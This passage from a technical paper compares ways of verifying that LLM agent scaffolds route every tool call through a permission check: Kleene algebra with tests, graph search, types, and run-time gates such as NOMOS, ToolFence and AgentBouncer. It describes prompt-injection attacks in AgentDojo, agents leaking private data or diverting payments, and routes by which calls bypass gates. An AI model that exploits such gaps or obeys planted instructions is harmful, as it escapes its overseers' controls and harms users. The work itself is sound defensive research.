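KAT would also miss the flaws that the rules often missed. Finding a gap in a list of forbidden commands requires a specification of what the list should contain, and KAT represents the check as k without showing the list's contents. KAT is better suited to finding a permission check that the code reaches only after the side effect, a fault that Zhang and colleagues describe but do not count. The expression for such code has x before k, so it fails the comparison with the automaton.

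OpenClaw's repository has 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, far too many to translate by hand. For a program this large, the realistic approach is to translate only the gateway and the loops around it, and to establish by other means that nothing else can execute a tool.

These audits show that the translator cannot rely on the framework's defaults without checking them. The audits don't measure how often each gap occurs in deployed scaffolds.

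### The objection from undecidability

Some researchers doubt that anyone can verify agents in advance. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), proves that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent respects a fixed set of permissions, Π. An agent respects Π if it never generates a sequence of actions that violates Π, whatever its input.

The proof uses the halting problem. No algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually halts on w. A verifier for agents would provide such an algorithm:

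1. Suppose that a verifier V always gives the right answer, "safe" or "unsafe".
2. For any M and w, construct an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions, simulate M on w, and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if M halts.
3. If M halts, the agent performs the deletion, so V answers "unsafe". If M runs forever, the deletion never happens, so V answers "safe".
4. V's answer therefore reveals whether M halts, which no algorithm can do in general. So V cannot exist.

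The proof treats the agent as an ideal computer that follows its prompt perfectly and never runs out of memory. Real agents fall short of this, but their limits don't make them much easier to check, because a finite machine of that size is still far too large to search.

A better reply is that the KAT proof does not need to determine whether M halts. When the agent from step 2 runs in the example loop, the prompt, M and w are all part of the model call m. The expression is therefore m (c k (g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c whatever they are, and it equals its annotated version. If M halts, the model proposes the deletion and the check determines whether it is allowed. If M runs forever, the model never proposes the deletion. The proof covers both cases.

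The objection is harder to answer if the simulation runs in the scaffold instead of the prompt. Suppose the scaffold code runs M one step p at a time and, once M has halted, executes a tool without a check (x). With h as the test that M has halted, this program is (¬h p)* h x. Deciding whether the real program ever reaches x is now as hard as the halting problem. The KAT check still returns an answer and reports a bypass, because p is uninterpreted and h may be true at any point.

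If M never halts, that report is a false alarm. To remove it, someone would have to assume that h never becomes true, which requires already knowing that M runs forever. The reply therefore still holds, but the check is not exact, because no algorithm can remove all such false alarms.

The reply also gives up any claim about the model's behaviour, because the equation covers only what the scaffold executes. Shi and colleagues want to know what the agent will try to do. In their example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. They also point out that a harmless-looking command may prepare for a harmful one. A security automaton can forbid only the sequences that someone has thought to specify. And if an approved call runs a script, the script may be any program, so the undecidable question arises again inside x.

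Shi and colleagues call static access control "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors", but their theorem doesn't establish this. A check that refuses every call outside Π keeps the executed calls within Π without having to predict what the agent will do. The check cannot judge the purpose of a permitted call, but that is a different limitation.

### What must be argued outside the algebra

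| Claim | How to support it |
|---|---|
| Every outside effect corresponds to an x. | Trace file, network and process functions back to the gateway, and keep credentials there. |
| Control enters the gateway only at the top. | Check all callers, including scheduled jobs, test endpoints and resumed sessions. |
| The expression matches the deployed code. | Translate a fixed version, and repeat the proof whenever the control flow or an assumed action changes. |
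| Each tool's class covers the most it can do. | Treat shells and code execution as writing unless a sandbox prevents it. |
| The tool executes exactly the call that the check approved. | Fix the arguments before the check, and check and use the same object. |
| Parallel calls cannot share an approval. | Use a lock, or give each call its own record and use it up in one indivisible step. |
| Sub-agents cannot avoid the check. | Make them use the same gateway, or prove the property for theirs. |
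| Changes to tools cancel what the scaffold knew about them. | Clear approvals, classify again, and compare definitions before each call. |
| Only the check can grant an approval. | Store the record where neither the model nor a tool can write. |
| Every assumption holds when something fails. | Read the error handling, and test with missing files, timeouts and crashes. |
| The check computes the policy, and the policy is right. | Prove or test the check separately, and have people review the rules. |

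## Choosing between KAT, a graph search and a run-time gate

A search through the program's control-flow graph, combined with the two-state security automaton, shows whether a scaffold has a bypass. It gives the same answer as KAT and is easier to explain. KAT is therefore worth choosing only for other questions, and for some of those a gate that checks each call at run time is better.

### The same answer from a graph search

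A control-flow graph has a node for each position in the program and an arrow for each step between positions. The search follows the arrows and updates the automaton's state as it goes. For the example loop, m (c k (g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c, it visits these pairs:

| Position | Automaton | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| before m | no approval | m leads to "after m", no approval |
| after m | no approval | c k g leads to "before x", approved; c k ¬g leads to "before d", no approval; ¬c ends the run |
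| before x | approved | x leads to "before m", approved |
| before d | no approval | d leads to "before m", no approval |
| before m | approved | m leads to "after m", no approval |

Every arrow leads to a pair already in the table or to the end of the run, so the search stops. It never reached the pair "before x" with "no approval", which would have meant a bypass. For the retry with new arguments, the search would reach that pair along the path m c k g x f m, which is how KAT's counterexample begins.

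The graph search agrees with the KAT check because the algorithm that decides e ≤ P also explores pairs. Each pair contains what remains of the scaffold, which corresponds to a position, and what remains of the permitted runs, which corresponds to an automaton state. Let Pre(e) describe the beginnings of runs. If the search also stores the value of each test until the next action, it reports a violation exactly when Pre(e) ≤ P fails.

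The search doesn't need to construct Pre(e), because it stops at the offending x whether or not the run could finish. So it catches the service that executes every proposal in an endless loop, which the annotated equation missed.

Researchers have checked programs in this way for more than two decades. In *MOPS*, Chen and Wagner (2002) model a C program as a pushdown automaton, a control-flow graph with a stack that records where each function call returns. One of their rules forbids a process from starting another program while it has root privileges. In their example, a function that should give up these privileges returns early if it can't look up the user, and the main program then starts a shell with full access. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it called a tool after a permission check returned without approving the call.

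Because it has a stack, the search can also follow sub-agents nested to any depth. A KAT expression covers only a fixed depth, and deeper nesting needs an argument by hand.

Chen and Wagner used their tool to find a known vulnerability in a beta version of the file server wu-ftpd and to verify that the next version had fixed it. Parsing the mail server sendmail, which has 53,000 lines of code, took 110 seconds, and the search took 95. Their guarantee covers only single-threaded programs without memory errors. It does not cover function pointers or signal handlers, so they had to insert the signal handling in wu-ftpd by hand. In *Model Checking One Million Lines of C Code*, Chen, Dean and Wagner later used the tool to look for five classes of vulnerability.

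MOPS assumes that the program may take either branch of any condition, so for the scaffold (c k + ¬c)(c x + ¬c o) it would raise the same false alarm as a translation that treats the model's decision as a free choice. Chen and Wagner suggest splitting each automaton state in two, one for each value of the condition. Atoms make the same distinction in KAT, so here too the algebra has no advantage in principle.

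Building the graph is usually harder than searching it. Hou and colleagues point out that an agent's code may register a tool in one place while a framework's dispatcher calls it later, with no direct call in the source. A KAT translation has to recover the same indirect calls.

### Attaching the approval to a value

A type checker can also look for missing permission checks, and it can detect a flaw that neither the graph nor the KAT expression shows. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) examines the Linux kernel, where developers had placed authorization checks by hand throughout the code. Each sensitive object carries the label "unchecked" when a function first obtains it and "checked" after an authorization. Functions that operate on such objects must receive checked ones, and the type checker CQUAL reports any path on which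 an unchecked object could reach them.

This exposed an exploitable flaw in file locking. The kernel authorized access to a file, then looked the file up again by its number before locking it. An attacker could make the number refer to a different file before the second lookup. In KAT, the approval g would stay true throughout because the expression doesn't identify the file. By contrast, the label "checked" belongs to the object that passed the check, so the object returned by a second lookup doesn't have it.

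A scaffold can apply this idea if `run_tool` accepts only an `ApprovedCall` object, which only the permission check can create. In a language that enforces both restrictions, the compiler rejects any code that passes a raw proposal to the tool. If the object is also immutable, nothing can change its arguments after the check.

The kernel analysis reported 524 type errors in four subsystems, most of them false alarms. After the researchers excluded functions that only initialise objects or count references to them, 126 errors remained. A scaffold with one gateway should produce far fewer false alarms.

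### What the algebra adds

A graph search checks one program, while the gateway lemma covers every scaffold that confines x to the gateway T = k (g x + ¬g d). The lemma is therefore useful to a library author, who can supply the gateway but has no access to the programs that customers will build around it. For a single scaffold, rerunning the search after each change works just as well.

Coq can also check KAT proofs, using Pous's library, but this is only a limited advantage over a graph search, whose table of visited pairs serves as a certificate. A short program can confirm that no arrow leads out of the table and that no pair in it is a violation.

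Assumptions are easier to review in KAT. An equation such as m g = 0 is stated with the theorem that depends on it, and a reviewer can compare it with the code for m. In a search tool, the same assumption may be hidden in an arrow of the automaton or in the program that extracts the graph, although the tool's author could list its assumptions too.

KAT can prove that two scaffolds behave alike, which a search for bypasses cannot do because a rewritten scaffold may have no bypasses and still do the wrong thing.

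### Checking a rewritten scaffold

Suppose a developer replaces the if-else in the example loop with two separate conditions:

```
check_permission(reply)               # k
if approved(reply):                   # g
    result = run_tool(reply)          # x
if not approved(reply):               # ¬g
    result = refusal_notice(reply)    # d
```

The old branch was g x + ¬g d. The new one is (g x + ¬g)(¬g d + g), which multiplies out to

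g x ¬g d + g x g + ¬g d.

If approvals last, we assume g x ¬g = 0. The first term is then 0 and g x g equals g x, so the new branch equals the old one. If approvals are single-use, we assume x g = 0. The middle term is then 0, and the first term becomes g x d because x always makes g false. This means the scaffold carries out an approved payment and then tells the model that the payment was refused. The model may then propose it again, and a user who believes the refusal may approve it again.

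A search for bypasses finds nothing wrong, because a check and an approval still come before every x. Comparing the new scaffold with the old one produces the run m c k g x ¬g d m ¬c, which only the new version allows. The developer might not notice the connection if the rewrite happened while approvals were lasting, because the bug would then appear only when someone later made them single-use, perhaps as a security improvement, without changing the loop.

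Compilers face the same problem, since they rewrite programs to make them faster and must not change what the programs do. Kozen and Patron used KAT in 2000 to certify a range of these optimizations. Debian's *compiler_opts.v*, a file in the Debian package of Pous's library, contains machine-checked versions of most of the proofs. For example, if p always makes a false, a following branch on a does nothing:

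if p = p¬a, then p (a q + ¬a) = p.

Another equation unrolls a loop, so that each pass can perform two rounds of the original. It needs no assumptions:

(a p)* ¬a = (a p (a p + ¬a))* ¬a.

The optimization closest to a permission check removes a test of whether an array index is within bounds:

"u; while b do {p; if a b then q else s; v}" equals "u; while b do {p; q; v}".

Here u is the set-up, b is the loop condition, and a and b together mean that the index is valid. The action q uses the array, s handles an invalid index, and p and v do the remaining work. The equation holds if the set-up makes a true, p does not affect the combined test a b, and a normal round of the loop does not affect a. Under these conditions the bounds test always succeeds, so the compiler can delete it along with s.

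A developer could use the same equation to justify deleting a permission test that never fails. This would be risky because the test might catch a run in which an assumption is false. For security code, it is safer to use such equations to show that adding a test changes nothing as long as the assumptions hold.

Coq proves most of the equations in the file with a single command. The others depend on actions commuting, so a person has to guide the proof. The same may be true when a developer moves a log entry in a scaffold.

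### Static tools made for agents

Graph search has already been used on agents. Xavier and colleagues delete human-review nodes and check whether sensitive tools remain reachable. They also follow policy automata through the extracted workflow graphs, as in the table above. They applied 15 policies of their own to their 18 workflows. The search found the violations that appeared in ten random runs of each workflow, plus one that the runs missed, in which no human reviewed an email after it was drafted. The search never needed more than 24 pairs.

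Deleting the review nodes gives a weaker result than following an automaton. It shows that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human review at least once, but it doesn't account for the reviewer's answer or require another review when the model changes its proposal. The retry with new arguments would pass this test if a person performed the check k, since the second execution still comes after a review. The automaton search can catch this retry, but only if someone writes a suitable rule. The tool's policy language can require one event between any two occurrences of another, so it can require a review between two executions.

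The result also depends on recognising the review nodes, which the tool does in LangGraph workflows by looking for "human" in a node's name. A review node without that word in its name causes a false alarm. Worse, a node that only formats text for human readers could be mistaken for a review and hide a bypass. The search also assumes that every conditional arrow can be taken, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false alarms this causes.

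*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that examines the code and configuration of the tools themselves. It traces data from a tool's parameters to dangerous operations, such as running a string as code, and looks for exposed passwords and configuration files that grant excessive access. On the paper's own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Among general-purpose scanners, Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both with no false alarms.

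Because Agent Audit traces data only within a single function, it can't establish that a permission check in another function always runs before the tool call. It can, however, test the KAT proof's premise that tools are classified correctly. If a tool classified as read-only passes the model's text to a shell, it is misclassified, and a proof that exempts read-only tools from approval gives little assurance.

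Before using any of these methods, someone has to decide what to require. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because the user has a medical appointment. The user agrees to the move, and the agent emails a colleague with the medical reason in the subject line. A proof that the user approved the calendar change would not have prevented this.

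Doshi and colleagues propose starting with a hazard analysis that lists the people the agent affects, what each could lose, and which behaviour would cause the loss. For the calendar agent, this produces a rule that no email may contain data that its recipient is not allowed to see. They then describe the tools and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length. The analyser found leaks only when the rules were left out, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people with the rules in place.

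This work demonstrates feasibility on one example, with no measurements of a deployed agent. An Alloy result covers only runs up to the chosen length, whereas the KAT proof covers runs of any length. But the hazard analysis addresses a gap that KAT leaves open, because proving an equation doesn't show that its author chose the right requirement.

### Gates that check each call

In a static proof, x stands for a payment of any amount to anyone. A run-time gate receives the actual amount and recipient, so it can enforce rules that the proof cannot express.

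*NOMOS* compiles a written policy into a gate that decides in microseconds without calling a model. The gate bases its decisions on tool results and the user's messages, and ignores the agent's claims. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it reduced the share of state-changing calls that violated the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer.

The gate also stopped every attack from reaching its goal in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent diverted a payment to someone already in the account's history, which the policy permits. Users also have to trust that the extracted rules match the policy, and sometimes the rules don't. In another part of the benchmark, one calendar entry got through because a compiled rule was weaker than the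 policy clause it came from.

A fixed policy can also be too strict for a particular request. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, NOMOS blocks the payment when the account number appears only in that file, because its rule allows only recipients whom the user named or has paid before. ToolFence (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead derives its permissions from the request. A language model that is given only the request and the tool descriptions lists the permitted tools, the allowed sources for their arguments, and a budget for each.

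ToolFence enforces this list with a Petri net, a model in which a step can happen only if the required tokens are available. The user's request creates a token for paying the account named in the bill. Tool output cannot create one, so a malicious message cannot authorize a payment to another account. With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell by 2.0 percentage points. In the runs that Li and colleagues timed, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without it.

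If the request turns out to need a tool that the list omitted, another language model decides whether to add a permission. That model is therefore in the trusted part of the system, along with the model that wrote the list and the controller between the agent and its tools.

*Agenra* adds limits on how often an agent may use a permission. Every call must satisfy both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application. The monitor counts each call against both limits before the tool runs, so failed calls are included.

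With such limits, relaxing a permission can easily block actions that the policy used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If the first permission is extended to cover either file, the agent can delete A twice, but it can no longer delete A and then B, because deleting A uses up the extended permission and the remaining one doesn't cover B.

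Agenra therefore compares the old and new versions of a policy, much as KAT compares two versions of a scaffold. On 51 revisions written for the evaluation, its checks certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. A revision that keeps every workflow working can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves everything the agent could do before, but also allows a second email. Agenra relies on the trusted Python code and on tools having only the effects that the application declares.

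*Metis* focuses on the routes to the gate. Approvals from a person, another program or a fixed policy all end at the same gate, and built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through one registry. In a test of ten cases across five routes, the gate made the expected decision every time. In another test, the gate and a restricted list of tools stopped a sub-agent from taking an unauthorized action, but the action succeeded when both protections were removed.

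Ten cases are little evidence for a claim about every route, which a graph search or a KAT proof could establish. *Metis* would still depend on each tool describing its own effects accurately. It also deliberately lets a call go ahead after the remaining fixed checks if the user has chosen to bypass permissions and the classifier that screens commands fails.

### Combining a gate with a proof about paths

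A run-time gate has no effect on a call that never reaches it, such as a retry by a wrapper below the gate. Li and colleagues assume that their controller handles every proposed call, and *Agenra* requires the code that dispatches calls to be protected. A KAT proof can show that the scaffold's own code sends every call through the gate.

The two guarantees fit together in one short calculation. Let a be the test that the pending call complies with the policy. If the gate k approves only calls that comply, then k g ¬a = 0. Inside the gateway T, this gives

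k g x = k g (a + ¬a) x = k g a x + k g ¬a x = k g a x.

So inserting the test a before x changes nothing. As with the gateway lemma, this result extends to every scaffold that confines x to T, and every call such a scaffold executes complies with the policy.

Both parts are necessary. In the retry with new arguments, the second x follows a new proposal m, and no equation implies that a holds at that point. If the gate sometimes approves a forbidden call, then k g ¬a = 0 is false, and the proof establishes only that the gate approved every executed call. It does not rule out errors in the gate's decisions.

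The calculation also doesn't cover what happens inside an approved tool. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that validates a software patch as advertised but also deletes a system file containing password data. A gate for tool calls allows the call because the request itself is harmless. The AgentBouncer system instead intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. It blocked the deletion and let the agent finish its task.

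Intercepting system calls reduces the need for a proof about paths, because even a forgotten retry or a second entry point has to go through the operating system to change a file. But this protection covers only the processes that AgentBouncer supervises. Joos and Pradel run the tools in a separate container and trust the scaffold outside it, so a tool that ran inside the scaffold's own process would need other protection.

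The decisions are less reliable than the interception. Fixed rules and stored decisions handle routine requests, and a language model judges whether each remaining request is necessary and safe. Across 340 attacks on software engineering agents, supervision reduced the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, so 36 still succeeded. The agent solved about as many tasks with supervision (72.94%) as without it (71.47%), but each task took 47 seconds longer and cost an extra $0.0036.

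System calls are also a poor place to check whether a user approved a particular payment. The amount and recipient are explicit in the tool call, but at the system-call level the payment is one network request among many. It makes sense to gate both tool calls and system calls for an agent that moves money and runs unfamiliar code.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method | Cost | What remains trusted |
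|---|---|---|---|
| Does this scaffold have a bypass? | Graph search with the two-state automaton | Extracting the graph; the search itself is fast | The graph and the meaning of each step |
| Is every scaffold built around this gateway free of bypasses? | The gateway lemma in KAT | One short proof | That all tool calls go through the gateway and control enters only at the top |
| Does a rewritten scaffold behave like the old one? | Equivalence in KAT | Translating both versions; proofs by hand if actions must commute | The translations and assumptions |
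| Does the tool receive the same call that the check examined? | Types or immutable values | Changes to the code, and false alarms in large programs | The type checker and the code that creates approved values |
| Can a tool's code do something dangerous with its input? | A code scanner such as Agent Audit | Seconds to run, plus time to review findings | The scanner's rules; data passed between functions needs another check |
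| Which rules does this agent need? | Hazard analysis, with a model in Alloy | Time from people who know the application | Their judgement, the labels on the data and the chosen length of runs |
| Does this call, with these arguments, comply with the policy? | A gate such as NOMOS, ToolFence or Agenra | A check on every call, and some legitimate calls refused | The rules, and that every call reaches the gate |
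| What does an approved tool do while it runs? | System-call mediation, as in AgentBouncer | Extra time and model calls for each task | The operating system, the supervised boundary and a fallible language model |
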